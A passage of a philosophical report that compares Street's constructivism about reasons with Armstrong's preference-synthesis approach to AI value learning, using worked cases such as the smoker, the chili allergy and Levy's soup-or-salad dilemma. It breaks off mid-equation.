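Wanting, unlike valuing, has no such rules. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog post on Street's paper, retells her example of a man who will die unless a surgeon amputates his diseased leg. If he values his life, he has a reason to have the operation. But he can go on wanting both to live and to keep his leg, even when he knows he can't do both.

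A reader of the blog replied that the man surely also values having a whole body, so a stronger desire to live would explain the case as well as a judgment would. The blogger largely agreed. He thought the distinction between desire and judgment worked only because Street was using "desire" for a fleeting conscious whim, and that it became unnecessary once desires could have different strengths. He may have conceded too much, because the man could have a strong and lasting desire to live without wanting surgery at all, but if he judges that he has conclusive reason to live, he must accept that he has a reason to have the surgery.

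Street denies that a normative judgment is an ordinary belief, because it motivates by its nature, but she also denies that it is a desire. *Applications in Metaethics* suggests that she would do better to call it an unusual kind of belief. Otherwise she has to give up either the idea that people can know what they have reason to do or the idea that knowing something involves believing it.

### Practical entailment

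Schwartz and Velasco accept Street's verdict about Ann but think Street describes it wrongly. When Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, and she ends up with a plan to buy a calculator. "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" is instead a claim about Ann, which she couldn't intend or carry out, so it can't be what follows from within her practical standpoint.

Street considered a similar worry in a footnote about Ben, who collects stamps. She accepted that nothing about Ben in particular follows from the nature of valuing, only the conditional claim that anyone with certain attitudes, including a love of stamp collecting, has reason to add to their collection. An observer who knows that Ben has those attitudes can then deduce that he has this reason. Schwartz and Velasco object that this is theoretical reasoning about Ben, whereas constructivists set out to explain reasons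 through the practical deliberation of the person who has them.

Their solution is to keep Ann's deliberation and use it to define when the claim about her is true. Let $U$ be the set of Ann's plans and beliefs. Then

$$U \models_p \text{to } \varphi$$

means that she does $\varphi$ in every possible world where all the beliefs in $U$ are true and she carries out all the plans in $U$. They call this relation practical entailment, and "Ann ought to $\varphi$" is true when it holds. Suppose Ann plans to count blades of grass and believes that buying a calculator is necessary for this and within her power. In every world that fits these attitudes she buys one, so she ought to buy one.

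This definition has awkward consequences when someone's beliefs are false or incomplete. The set contains Ann's beliefs, but in Street's original case she presumably hasn't yet realised what a calculator would do for her, and without that belief the set doesn't entail buying one. Worse, Schwartz and Velasco accept that someone ought to take any means she believes necessary to an end she intends. A driver who wrongly believes she must go south to reach Amarillo, Texas, therefore ought to drive south. Street avoids this by testing judgments against the facts, and the formal version could do the same if facts replaced the beliefs in $U$.

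Their definition of having a reason fits the original Ann better. A person has a reason to do something if doing it makes a state of affairs she values more probable. If the probabilities reflect the facts, Ann has a reason to buy a calculator even if she has never thought about one. She would also have a reason if she could manage with pencil and paper, a case that Street's rule about necessary means doesn't settle. The definition is very broad, however. Someone far to the south of Amarillo who wants to be there has a reason to walk, although driving would be much more sensible.

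Most ends, like the trip to Amarillo, can be reached by more than one means. The traveller could drive, take the bus, hitchhike or walk, so her plans and beliefs don't strictly entail any of these. For such cases, Schwartz and Velasco introduce a function $D$ that ranks the options given the person's attitudes $U$. If $D(\text{drive}, U)$ is higher than the value for every alternative, she ought to drive. If driving and taking the bus tie for first place, she ought to do one or the other, but neither in particular.

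The ranking function is also needed when plans conflict. Suppose Ann plans to count grass, believes she needs a calculator to do it, and plans never to own one. No possible world fits all three attitudes. Under the strict definition, she ought to do whatever she does in every world that fits them. Since there are no such worlds, this condition is trivially met by every action, so she ought to buy a calculator, ought not to buy one, and ought to do everything else as well.

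Schwartz and Velasco mention that options could be ranked by how many of the person's strong values each satisfies, but require only that deliberation involves some rough ranking and that the ranking method is independent of the values it ranks. Counting values has a weakness like the one Armstrong found in adding up preferences. Suppose a traveller values saving money and comfort. If the bus is cheap and driving is comfortable, each option satisfies one value and they tie. If she lists comfort as two values, legroom and quiet, driving wins by two to one, although she cares about the same things as before.

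### What gives the rules authority

If a person's reasons come from applying certain rules to her values, why should she obey the rules? The philosopher R. Jay Wallace put this question to constructivists, and Schwartz and Velasco set out three possible answers. The rules might come from the person's own values, but then someone with different values could escape them. They might be basic normative truths, but then the constructivist has become a realist about a few truths. Or they might not be normative at all, in which case it is hard to see why anyone should follow them.

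Schwartz and Velasco choose the last answer. Whether Ann buys a calculator in every world where she carries out her plans is not a normative question. If her attitudes entail buying one and she doesn't, she violates only the norm that she ought to buy a calculator, not a higher law about taking the means to one's ends. They compare the demand for such a law to a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until he has also accepted a principle saying that it follows. Then he needs another principle to connect the first one to the conclusion, and so on, so he never draws it.

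This also helps with a regress that the philosopher Dale Dorsey raised and Sankaran reports. If "Ann should buy a calculator" is true because it withstands scrutiny, the claim that it withstands scrutiny seems to need something to make it true as well. If that claim is true because it withstands scrutiny too, the explanation never ends. On Schwartz and Velasco's account, the explanation ends immediately, because a claim about entailment isn't normative and doesn't have to withstand scrutiny to be true.

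Sankaran still sees a tension in Street's own version. If Ann's judgments alone settle what follows from them, whatever she thinks follows does follow, and she can't be mistaken. If something else settles it, part of the standard comes from outside her standpoint. Sankaran answers that the community in which Ann reasons fixes the content of her judgments, and with it what they commit her to. Ann can then be wrong, but her reasons depend partly on other people.

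*Applications in Metaethics* raises a more basic difficulty about the traveller to Rome. It is willing to suppose that the first three steps are true simply because of what judging is, but holds that the move from them to the conclusion needs a normative assumption. Suppose Ann judges that her brother has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and flying is the only way. The judgment that he has a reason to fly then withstands scrutiny from Ann's standpoint, but it plainly doesn't follow that he has one. Something has to explain why Ann's standpoint settles her own reasons and not his. The concept of judging doesn't seem to explain this, because she judges in the same way in both cases.

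Street says that she relies only on intuitions about what is recognisably a case of valuing. She could also answer that the last step is constructivism itself, and that her evolutionary argument against realism supports it. That seems a reasonable defence, but her view would then depend on that argument succeeding, because the rules of judging would not be enough to establish the view.

### Defining constructivism by a standpoint

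Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argued that philosophers were wrong to define constructivism by a procedure. She uses the example, retold by Schwartz and Velasco, of a baseball player sliding into second base. In her view, he is safe because that follows from what happened on the field and the rules of baseball, whereas a procedural theory might hold that he is safe if an ideal umpire would call him safe. In the same way, Ann's reasons are whatever follows from her standpoint, and any procedure is just a way of working them out.

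Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, thinks Street's definition is an improvement but excludes too much. David Gauthier, for instance, explains morality by what people with different desires would each find it rational to go along with. His theory starts from desires and has no single standpoint, yet philosophers usually count him as a constructivist. Rawls and Scanlon don't seem to think that the rules of reasoning are part of what valuing is, so the definition would exclude them too.

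Southwood also points out that the rule about means has two readings. On the narrow reading, if Ann judges that she has sufficient reason to count grass and that she can't do it without a calculator, the rule requires her to judge that she has reason to buy one. On the wide reading, the rule only forbids her to make both of those judgments while denying that she has reason to buy a calculator. She could also comply by giving up her judgment that she has reason to count. The wide reading never requires any particular judgment, so nothing about calculators would follow from her standpoint. Street's verdict therefore depends on the narrow reading, which some philosophers reject.

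Southwood also finds the definition too weak to distinguish constructivism from theories that derive reasons from desires. He would define constructivism in terms of correct reasoning. People usually suppose that reasoning correctly means responding to reasons that already exist, whereas a constructivist explains those reasons by the standards of correct reasoning.

By this definition, Armstrong's procedure is probably not constructivism, because nobody deliberates by minimising the squared errors in a list of weights. Armstrong does say that he constructs the utility function, but his method looks more like the theories that Southwood distinguishes from constructivism, in which a process such as "preference laundering" cleans up what a person wants.

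### Ann's preferences and the machine

Armstrong's machine would look for Ann's preferences in her mental models. Suppose it finds that she prefers a day with a correct running total to a day without one, with a weight of 20, and prefers keeping ten pounds to spending them, with a weight of 1. These weights are invented, but they are enough to run the procedure. The two preferences concern different things, so the fit is exact:

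$$U_H = 20C - S,$$

where $C$ is 1 if her total is correct and $S$ is 1 if she spends the money. If she would get the total wrong without a calculator, buying one scores 19 and not buying one scores 0. An AI acting on this function would get her the calculator, so the two approaches agree.

The function has no term for the calculator, so the calculator's value comes entirely from the AI's prediction of how it would affect Ann's total, much as Street derives Ann's reason from her love of counting and a fact about calculators. Suppose Ann dislikes calculators because she thinks they get sums wrong. Armstrong's agenda would remove this preference or make it conditional on calculators getting sums wrong. On Street's view, Ann's judgment that she has reason to avoid them also fails the test because it rests on a mistaken belief.

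Armstrong's and Street's verdicts can differ when Ann has a preference that she doesn't regard as a reason. Suppose she likes imagining herself kicking the heads off dandelions more than imagining herself leaving them alone, but she sees no reason to kick them. She is choosing between two lawns that are equally good for counting, and only one has dandelions. Armstrong's machine would give the preference a small weight and rank the lawn with dandelions higher, unless a meta-preference cancelled it. On Street's view, Ann has no reason to choose either lawn over the other.

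The difference is whether Ann takes something to be a reason, and she could do that without being aware of it. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, Street also allows for unconscious normative judgments, so Armstrong's interest in unconscious preferences doesn't explain the difference.

The approaches also differ in where their rules come from. For Street, Ann must grant that she has a reason to take the necessary means to her ends, because otherwise she wouldn't be judging that she had reason to pursue those ends. Armstrong has the machine combine her preferences by minimising squared errors because that formula gave sensible results, not because it follows from what preferring is. Ann's synthesis meta-preferences could change how the machine combines her other preferences, but his agenda combines the synthesis meta-preferences themselves by the standard method, which her preferences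 can't change.

Street's rules have a better claim to authority partly because they settle so little. They imply that Ann has some reason to buy a calculator, but they don't determine how many pounds a correct total is worth, and a machine that has to spend her money needs that figure.

### The man with a false hope

Armstrong's deluded man hopes a relationship will make him happy and respected. If it would in fact make him miserable, Armstrong's machine would steer him away from it.

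Street can reach nearly the same verdict. The man judges that he has reason to be happy and respected, and he wrongly believes that dating this person is the way to become both. Given the facts, his other judgments don't support the judgment that he has reason to ask for a date. This holds even if he never discovers his mistake, just as Ann doesn't have to find out about calculators. Schwartz and Velasco's definition of "ought" would handle his case badly, because it implies that if he planned to be happy and believed the relationship was necessary for that, he ought to pursue it.

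Both corrections depend on why he wants the relationship. Suppose he would value it for its own sake, even if he knew it would bring him neither happiness nor respect. Armstrong's machine should then record a preference for the relationship itself and weigh it against the misery. Street's answer depends on what a judgment must do to withstand scrutiny. On Greif's reading, the person's other judgments, together with the facts, must entail it. Nothing else the man values entails that this relationship is worth having for its own sake, so on that reading the judgment has no support. Sankaran sometimes describes the test as one of compatibility, which the judgment could pass if nothing else the man valued counted against it.

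Even when the verdicts match, their practical consequences differ. Street's verdict concerns only what the man has reason to do. It doesn't give anyone else permission to interfere, and whether a friend has reason to warn him depends on the friend's values. Armstrong's utility function is a goal for a machine, so a conclusion about what would be better for the man gives the machine a reason to intervene in his life.

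### Two kinds of coherence

Both accounts require a person's attitudes to fit together, but in different senses. Street's constitutive requirements are conditions for judging at all. Armstrong's utility function requires axiomatic coherence, including completeness (the person ranks every pair of outcomes) and transitivity (if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C).

The diner from the start of the report meets Street's requirements but not Armstrong's. Suppose she judges that liking one available dessert better than another is a reason to choose it. She doesn't judge that anything both is and isn't a reason, and she doesn't deny that she has a reason to take the means to any of her ends. So her judgments are genuine, even though they rank the desserts in a circle.

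Street could argue that transitivity is also a constitutive requirement, because nobody who saw the circle could really hold all three comparisons. That seems doubtful, since the diner can notice the circle and still prefer the cherry pie when choosing only between it and the mousse.

Suppose the kitchen runs out of maple pie. On Street's view, the diner has a reason to choose the cherry pie over the mousse, because she likes the cherry pie better. If her three preferences have equal weights, Armstrong's formula gives all the desserts the same utility, so an assistant using it would have no reason to bring her the cherry pie rather than the mousse. The assistant could avoid this by treating the menu as part of the outcome, but it would then need a separate value for each dessert on each menu.

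Street's view can also give the diner a reason to break the circle. If each swap costs a pound, three swaps leave her with the mousse she started with and three pounds less. If she judges that she has conclusive reason not to waste money this way, she has a reason to refuse at least one swap, since that is the only way to avoid the loss. This reason depends on her values, so if she enjoyed the trading and thought it well worth three pounds, she might have no reason to stop.

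## Chili and cigarettes: when one value is held more strongly than another

A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to lead a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, and she is allergic to them. Street's rule about means gives her a reason not to eat the chili, but it doesn't settle which of the two judgments she should give up.

Armstrong's machine would look up and compare the weights of the preferences. Street also thinks the stronger judgment should win, but she means something different by "stronger".

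### Three ways to settle a conflict

Another of Street's cases from 2008 is Alex, who enjoys smoking and also values his health in later life. If he already has a view about how much future health a present pleasure is worth, Street would use that view to settle the conflict. According to *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)*, people often hold such judgments implicitly.

Alex can be wrong about the trade-off. Suppose he thinks that he has strong reasons to accomplish certain projects in his seventies and that they require good health. He may then be giving his health too little importance by his own standards. In a passage that Greif quotes, Street describes such a person as "underestimating how important his future health is to him".

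The woman with the chili may never have compared the two things she values. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that, in this case, Street gives priority to the judgment that is more deeply the woman's own. If she is like most people, her judgment about a long life supports many of her other judgments about reasons, and they support it in return. For instance, she may hope to see her children grow up, which requires staying alive. Very little else in her life depends on the chili, so she ought not to eat it.

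If neither method works, Street allows that the person may face a dilemma with no answer. She is reluctant to conclude this often, because many apparent dilemmas probably come from not knowing enough facts. Someone in a real dilemma may have to make what she calls a radical choice, one made for no reason. A utility function can rate two options equally, but it doesn't distinguish a person who is torn between them from one who doesn't mind which they get.

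Armstrong's procedure can produce the same conclusion about Alex as Street's view without requiring his opinion on the trade-off. Suppose smoking has a weight of 5 for him and good health a weight of 3. He also wants to build a boat in his seventies, which has a weight of 6, and smoking would halve his chance of doing it. Continuing to smoke then gains 5, loses 3 for his health and an expected 3 for the boat, for a total of $-1$. Alex thought smoking was worth it because he compared it only with his health.

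The weights in this example are invented. If Alex gave his health a weight of 3 only because he wants to build the boat, the machine has counted the boat twice, and correcting this would put smoking ahead by 2.

### Depth and intensity

Depth, in Street's sense, depends on how a judgment connects with the person's other judgments, while Armstrong's weight measures how strongly the person prefers one imagined situation to another. Deeper judgments usually have more weight, since people tend to feel strongly about things on which much of their life depends. When depth and weight differ, the machine can often compensate by prediction, as it does with Alex's boat.

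Prediction doesn't help when one judgment supports another without causing anything. For example, a teacher marking exams might think that one pupil's insolence all year is a reason to lower the boy's mark. He feels this strongly, with a weight of 9. He also thinks he should mark every script by the same standard, but he feels this only mildly, with a weight of 3. This second judgment fits with much else he believes, including that referees shouldn't favour the home side, that his employer once passed him over unfairly, and that his children should get equal shares. His grudge has no support outside his dealings with this one boy.

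On Street's view, the judgment about a common standard is deeper, so the teacher has conclusive reason to give the boy the mark he earned. Armstrong's machine would compare 9 with 3 and prefer the lower mark. Its predictions don't change this, because one unfair mark won't affect any referee, employer or child.

The machine might group the teacher's preferences about fairness because they are similar. But if it gives the group their average weight, four preferences with a weight of 3 become one preference with a weight of 3, which loses most of what makes the judgment deep. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the related point that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values.

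Armstrong could reach Street's verdict if the teacher had a strong enough meta-preference for being fair. He also suggests giving some conditional preferences more weight when they fit a consistent story about who the person is or wants to be, which comes close to Street's idea of depth. If he extended this suggestion to all preferences, the two approaches would disagree less often, though he would still have to decide how much weight to add for a good fit.

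Depth isn't easy to measure either. The number of supporting judgments, like the number of a traveller's values, depends on how we divide them up. The teacher's belief in equal shares could count as one judgment or as three, one for each child.

It is also unclear why the deeper judgment should take priority. A reader of *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* pointed out that an inconsistency between two judgments doesn't show which of them to give up. Scientists who find that a hypothesis conflicts with the data sometimes keep the hypothesis and revise another part of their theory.

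The blogger answered with the case of Mark, a surgeon who has devoted his life to helping the sick. Someone offers him a large sum to botch an operation, with almost no risk of punishment. Refusing fits everything he has believed so far, but the offer might also be his chance to become a different sort of person. The blogger wasn't sure what a constructivist could say against accepting, except that Mark would have to overhaul far more of his values, which is "not a negligible reason" to refuse. That may be good advice for Mark, but Street needs a rule of reasoning that is more than good advice.

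### Does valuing require putting the stronger value first?

Greif argues that Street isn't entitled to her rule of priority. In his example, if a smoker named Joe starts from the value he places on long-term health, he concludes that he shouldn't smoke. If he starts from his enjoyment of smoking, he concludes that he needn't live longer. Street would have him start with whichever value he holds more strongly. Like her rule about means, this rule has to be a constitutive requirement, so anyone who broke it would not be valuing at all.

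Greif finds it hard to believe that Joe stops valuing whenever he follows the weaker value. Suppose Joe's health matters more to him, but he reasons from the value he places on smoking and keeps smoking. He may be irrational, but he still bases his decision on something he values. Greif adds that this rule would conflict with another part of Street's theory, where she wants to allow that people can underestimate how much something matters to them. If Joe weren't valuing at all, he wouldn't be underestimating how much his health matters to him, because he wouldn't be making a judgment that could be mistaken.

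Without the rule, Joe's reasons depend on an arbitrary starting point, and Street accepts that there would then be no fact about what his reasons are. A further judgment about the order in which to consider his values would solve the problem, but Greif doubts that people normally have one. He concludes that, on Street's theory, people who lack such a judgment have no reasons at all.

This conclusion goes too far. Whichever value Joe starts with, he has a reason not to fall asleep holding a lit cigarette, since a fatal fire would end both his smoking and his health. And if he judges only that he has *some* reason to smoke and *some* reason to protect his health, the two judgments are compatible, and he only has to settle which reason is stronger.

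The best constructivist reply is probably that Greif has tested the wrong thing. He says himself that Street's construction is not a psychological process, so the value Joe starts deliberating from can't determine what his reasons are. The constitutive connection must be between judgments. If Joe judges that his health matters more than smoking, he thereby judges that he has more reason to protect his health when he can't have both. If he said, with all this clearly in mind, that his health mattered more but that he had more reason to smoke, we would doubt that he meant both. We would doubt a traveller in the same way if he said he must get to Rome but saw no reason to buy a ticket.

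The reply still allows Joe to make mistakes. He might smoke out of weakness, against his own judgment. He might also sincerely judge that smoking matters more because he has forgotten how many of his plans depend on his health. He also doesn't need an opinion about the order in which to consider his values. It is enough for him to think, for example, that a cigarette after dinner isn't worth a week in hospital, and most smokers probably have many such thoughts.

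However, the reply defends only Street's appeal to trade-offs. It doesn't show that the better-supported judgment must win when a person has never compared the two. The woman with the chili could try to avoid a priority rule by testing each judgment against all the others at once. Her hopes for her children support her judgment about a long life, and the judgment about the chili has no such support. But she must also test the judgment about a long life against the one about the chili, which counts against it because of the nuts, so she has judgments both for and against it. If she sets the chili aside first, she gets Street's verdict, but she has then chosen an order in which to test her judgments.

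She could instead restore consistency by giving up as few judgments as possible. Giving up the chili is enough, whereas keeping it would mean giving up the long life and every hope that requires her to be alive. The rule is sensible, but someone who gave up more than she had to would still be valuing things. Greif's objection therefore seems to succeed against priority for depth and to fail against trade-off judgments.

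Greif suspects that the concept of valuing is too imprecise to settle such questions. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, he notes that Street words even her rule about means in slightly different ways. Some versions concern conclusive reasons, and others concern reasons in general. If the rule followed directly from the concept of valuing, its correct wording should be fairly obvious.

The objection doesn't apply to Armstrong, but only because he presents his way of combining weights as his own choice. If the woman asked why her stronger preference should count for more, he couldn't say that she was already committed to combining them that way.

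### When adding produces a compromise

In his agenda, Armstrong expected that adding up weighted preferences would make compromises appear naturally. Joe's smoking is a simple test. Let $x$ be the share of his present smoking that he keeps up, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Suppose his pleasure is worth $2x$ and the harm to his health costs $3x$. The sum is

$$2x - 3x = -x,$$

which is highest at $x = 0$. Joe should give up completely, and his enjoyment of smoking has no influence on the result.

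Now suppose that the harm grows faster than the amount he smokes, so that it costs $3x^2$. The sum becomes

$$2x - 3x^2,$$

which is highest at $x = 1/3$. Joe should cut down by two thirds.

Both versions fit everything Joe has said if he has compared only smoking as he does now with not smoking at all. Both give the pleasure of his current smoking a value of 2 and the harm a value of −3. They differ in how the machine generalises his answers to amounts of smoking in between. It could learn more by asking him about those amounts, and medical facts would help if he cares about how long he lives. But he may have no settled view about how bad half the damage would be.

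The replacement for addition in *Toy model piece 5* doesn't change this. If $d$ is the utility of smoking as he does now minus the utility of not smoking, the formula minimises

$$2(2-d)^2 + 3(3+d)^2,$$

and the answer is $d = -1$, the same as the sum. If the machine doesn't generalise at all, no preference connects the amounts in between to the other two outcomes. The rule that gives every unconnected group the same average utility then puts each of them at $-1/2$, and giving up wins again.

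When the benefit and the cost are both linear, so is their sum, and the best amount is therefore either the minimum or the maximum unless every amount is equally good. A compromise requires a nonlinear preference or another option. Aggressive games give Armstrong's altruist with murderous impulses such an option. Similarly, nicotine gum that gave Joe half the pleasure with a harm of 0.2 would score 0.8, higher than any amount of smoking in either version.

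In *Toy model piece 2*, Armstrong imagined a world of 100 people in which more smiling is better, except that it becomes creepy when 95 or more people smile. With equal weights on the two preferences, utility rises slowly until 94 people are smiling and then drops sharply. Stopping at 94 is a reasonable compromise, and it depends surprisingly little on the weights. The dislike of creepy smiling needs only about 0.4% of the weight of the preference for more smiling to keep the number at 94. Below that threshold, it has no effect on the choice, and everyone smiles.

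He then reversed both preferences, so that smiling was bad but nearly universal smiling was good. Now no choice of weights produces a compromise. The best number of smiling people is 0 until the second preference has about 1.93 times the weight of the first, and then it jumps to 100.

These thresholds also depend on how the machine puts the two preferences on a common scale. Armstrong divided each preference by the gap between its best world and its average world, a method he chose "somewhat arbitrarily" from several. He liked it because he thought a preference against only a few worlds should be able to rule them out, since many others remain. If he had used the gap between the best and worst worlds, the 0.4% threshold would have been 6%.

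Armstrong wrote that the proper way to settle the matter would be to ask why people value smiles and why universal smiling disturbs them, rather than to rely on arithmetic alone. Perhaps they value happiness and fear that something unnatural is causing the smiles. Street would ask similar questions, because the answers are further judgments that can be used to test the first two.

### One strong value against three weaker ones

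Greif describes a closeted lesbian whose sexual orientation conflicts with her fear of rejection, her religion and her moral condemnation of homosexuality. Her wish to live as a lesbian is stronger than any one of these, but the three together might be stronger than that wish. Greif asks what it would mean for several values to be collectively stronger than one, and he doesn't think the concept of valuing contains an answer.

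Armstrong's procedure has to supply one. If her wish to live openly has a weight of 5 and each of the three opposing preferences has a weight of 2, simple addition favours staying closeted by 6 to 5. But her religion and her moral condemnation may be so closely related that the machine treats them as one preference with their average weight of 2. Living openly is then favoured by 5 to 4, or by 5 to 2 if the machine groups all three.

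The least-squares formula gives another set of results. With the three preferences kept apart, it minimises

$$5(5-d)^2 + 3 \cdot 2(2+d)^2,$$

where $d$ is the advantage of living openly. The minimum is at $d = 13/11$, or about 1.18, so this formula favours living openly even without any grouping.

| Treatment of the three weaker preferences | Advantage of living openly, by adding | Advantage of living openly, by fitting |
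|---|---|---|
| Kept apart | $-1$ | 1.18 |
| Religion and moral condemnation grouped | 1 | 1.89 |
| All three grouped | 3 | 3 |

The two methods give different results in the first row because the formula uses each weight twice. When preferences directly oppose each other, it in effect compares the sums of their squared weights, here 25 against 12. Three preferences with a weight of 2 are enough to outweigh her wish by addition, but the formula would require seven. Armstrong adopted the formula to fix double counting, and it tends to favour one strong preference over several weak ones as a side effect.

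Street would first check what the three weaker values depend on. If the woman wrongly believes that her friends would reject her, much of her reason to hide disappears. Her condemnation of homosexuality may also depend on false factual beliefs. If both values survive this check, however, Street's appeal to depth may favour staying closeted. The woman's religion may support her moral views and connect with her family, her friendships and her plans, and Street thinks such connections make a judgment deeper. Armstrong's machine would instead group her religious and moral preferences because they are similar, which reduces their influence.

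Armstrong acknowledges that there are many ways to carry out the synthesis, but he hopes the choice between them won't matter much because each should avoid disaster. He has a reasonable argument that they would avoid it. People have strong, general preferences against the worst outcomes, such as everyone's death, and almost any way of combining preferences would respect these.

The argument is much weaker in the case of the lesbian, who has strong preferences on both sides. Neither outcome is a disaster in Armstrong's sense, but the decision may affect her life more than any other she makes. The hope therefore seems plausible for catastrophes and doubtful for hard personal decisions, where opposing preferences are often close in strength. Designers could reduce the danger by running several versions of the synthesis and leaving the decision to her when their results differ, but the AI would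 then no longer be relying on a single utility function.

### Whether strength can be measured

All these calculations assume that each preference already has a strength. As Greif notes, Street doesn't say how to determine the strength of a person's values, which also makes it hard to tell whether Alex is making a mistake or has changed his values if he keeps smoking. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals would give an estimate, but the person's answers may vary.

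*Full toy model for preference learning* includes a possible response to this. The robot has a synthesis meta-preference for reducing each weight by its standard deviation, so a preference counts for less the more the robot's answers about it vary. This could work badly for the lesbian. Suppose her wish to live openly has an average weight of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, because on some days fear makes it hard for her to admit to it, while the three opposing preferences never vary. Her fear would then reduce the weight of her wish to 3, and even the least-squares formula would favour staying closeted.

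There may also be no definite strength to measure. In *The verdictive organization of desire*, Baker (2017) discusses people who deliberate by asking what they want to do, which he takes to mean asking which of their desires is strongest. He argues that a person's judgment about what she wants most sometimes partly determines what she wants most, and so makes itself true. The judgment would work rather like an umpire's call in a game where the call is final. In such cases, her desires would not have had a fully settled order before she made up her mind.

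If Baker is right, Armstrong's short questions sometimes help create the weight they are meant to reveal. If the machine predicts that the woman would say "living openly" after one wording and "my family" after another, either answer might become true once she gave it. An average of the two would describe a compromise she has never reached, and the machine might do better to let her decide.

Baker's argument is about desires, and Street insists that normative judgments are something else. If judgments about importance work in a similar way, a person's view about trade-offs would partly determine how much each value matters, which would help explain why Street can rely on that view. But it would also leave less room for error. If Alex's judgment that smoking is worth the risk fully determined how much his health mattered to him, he couldn't be underestimating its importance to him. Baker claims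 only that such judgments determine this sometimes and in part, so Alex's plans for his seventies could still show that he is wrong.

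## Soup or salad: when conflicting judgments are equally strong

Nina thinks she ought to have something for lunch, and the café has only soup and salad. She judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, but also the salad rather than the soup, and she knows she can't have both. Street's appeal to depth doesn't help, because Nina holds both judgments weakly and nothing else in her life depends on either.

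The case comes from *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*. Yair Levy published it in *The Journal of Value Inquiry* in 2019, according to his Tel Aviv University page, *Dr. Yair Levy*. He insists that Nina, the person in his example, isn't dithering, because a ditherer tries out each judgment without accepting either, and Nina accepts both. Levy thinks both judgments are mistaken. The dishes are about equally tasty, filling and cheap, so she has some reason to choose each but no conclusive reason to choose either. He argues that Street can't reach this verdict.

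### How two judgments become none

To judge that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, Nina must judge that the reasons for the soup outweigh the reasons for the salad. She claims to judge this and, at the same time and in full awareness, the opposite. According to Street, nobody can genuinely judge both. In the case of the traveller to Rome, only one of his two claims had to fail to express a real judgment. Nina's two claims are so alike that nothing could make one genuine and the other not, and Levy concludes that neither is.

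On Street's view, facts about the food give Nina reasons only if she judges that they do. She knows that both dishes are tasty and filling, but Levy stipulates that she doesn't take these facts as reasons for choosing either dish. Without her two failed judgments, she has no reason to have either.

If Nina had judged only that she ought to have the soup, she would have had a conclusive reason to have it. Strangely, she loses that reason when she adds an equally firm judgment in favour of the salad, and she gains no conclusive reason to have the salad either.

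A constructivist might reply that anyone who judges that she ought to have the soup also judges that she has *some* reason to have it. Nina can judge that she has some reason to have each dish without contradicting herself, so she could keep these weaker judgments. Levy answers that only a genuine judgment can imply another. If Nina never managed to judge that she ought to have the soup, she has made no judgment that could imply the weaker one.

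### Starting from lunch

Nina's judgment that she ought to have something for lunch is coherent, so her reasons for having each dish might come from this judgment. But Street's rule about means covers only necessary means, and neither dish is necessary, because the other would do. Levy considers several ways to extend the rule.

Suppose that anyone who ought to achieve an end has a reason to take any means sufficient for it. Nina would then have a reason to choose each dish. But the philosopher John Broome pointed out that someone who ought to relieve her hunger could do so by killing herself, and she seems to have no reason at all to do that. Defenders of the principle reply that she does have a reason, but one so weak that it would be misleading to mention it.

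Levy thinks this reply can't help Street. Most people judge that they have no reason to kill themselves, and this may be one of their deepest judgments. Under the principle, a trivial reason derived from hunger would defeat this judgment, although Street wants deep judgments to defeat shallow ones. She also can't assume that people mean only that they have no *weighty* reason. Broome explicitly rejects the principle, so when he denies having any reason, he means that he doesn't have even a trivial one.

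A restricted version says that a person has a reason to take a sufficient means to her end unless she judges that she has none. Levy objects that Street would have to allow the same exception for necessary means. A traveller who doesn't realise that flying is the only way to Rome may well judge that he has no reason to board a plane. If that judgment could cancel his reason to fly, it would also undercut his judgment that he must get to Rome, since Street thinks nobody can hold an end while rejecting the necessary means to it. By the same logic, a hungry person who sees no reason to kill herself, though doing so would end her hunger, wouldn't count as judging that she ought to relieve it.

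This is probably Levy's weakest argument, because Street has a good reason to treat the two kinds of means differently. Someone who knowingly rejects the only way to Rome can't get there, which makes us doubt that he meant to go, but Nina could reject the soup and still have lunch. The exception can therefore apply to sufficient means but not to necessary ones. Street would still have to show that the restricted principle is part of what judging is. That is less clear, since someone can think she ought to have lunch without having formed any view in favour of soup.

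In the last rescue, Nina must have the soup or the salad to have lunch, because the café has nothing else, so Street's existing rule gives her a reason to have one or the other. A further principle would turn this into a reason to have the soup and a reason to have the salad. Levy rejects this principle with a variant of Broome's example. Someone might judge that, to be rid of her hunger, she ought to have lunch or kill herself, and still have no reason to kill herself.

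Even without the further principle, Nina has more guidance than Levy suggests. He says that accepting Street's result would amount to telling her to have nothing for lunch, but he concedes in a footnote that Street can derive a reason to have the soup or the salad. If Nina walks out hungry, she acts against that reason, and a friend could sensibly tell her to take whichever is nearer. She lacks only a reason to have the soup in particular or the salad in particular.

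Schwartz and Velasco's 2018 version of constructivism, which isn't a reply to Levy, also gives Nina a reason to have each dish, however confused her judgments about them are. On their definition, a person has a reason to do whatever makes something she values more probable. But Broome's example applies to this definition too, because it implies that someone who values being rid of her hunger has at least a slight reason to kill herself.

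### How much Nina's case proves

Levy accepts that people like Nina are uncommon, but points out that this does not defend Street, who herself says that a theory of value must hold up in hypothetical cases. That seems right, but it is hard to imagine Nina without making her more ordinary than she is. A customer who says she must have the soup, and then says she must have the salad, usually means that both look good. In that case she has judged that there is a reason for each, and Street's view gives her the reasons Levy thinks she should have.

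Levy excludes this interpretation. His customer doesn't count taste, price or a full stomach in favour of either dish, so it isn't obvious that she has a reason to have the soup in particular, unless tasty food gives people reasons whatever they think about it, as a realist might say. Levy distinguishes his problem from the older complaint that constructivism gives people too few reasons, for example no reason to save a drowning child if they don't see one. His case seems to depend on that complaint more than he admits. His new point is that a person can lose a reason by making an additional judgment, and Street has no obvious answer to that.

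Levy expects Korsgaard's constructivism to face the same problem, because she bases reasons on acts of will, which must also be coherent. Nobody appears to have published a reply to him.

### The machine's tie

Armstrong's procedure returns an answer for Nina immediately. Suppose that it finds two opposed preferences, each with weight $w$, and let $d$ be the utility of the soup minus the utility of the salad. The rule in *Toy model piece 5* then minimises

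$$(d-w)^2 + (d+w)^2 = 2d^2 + 2w^2.$$

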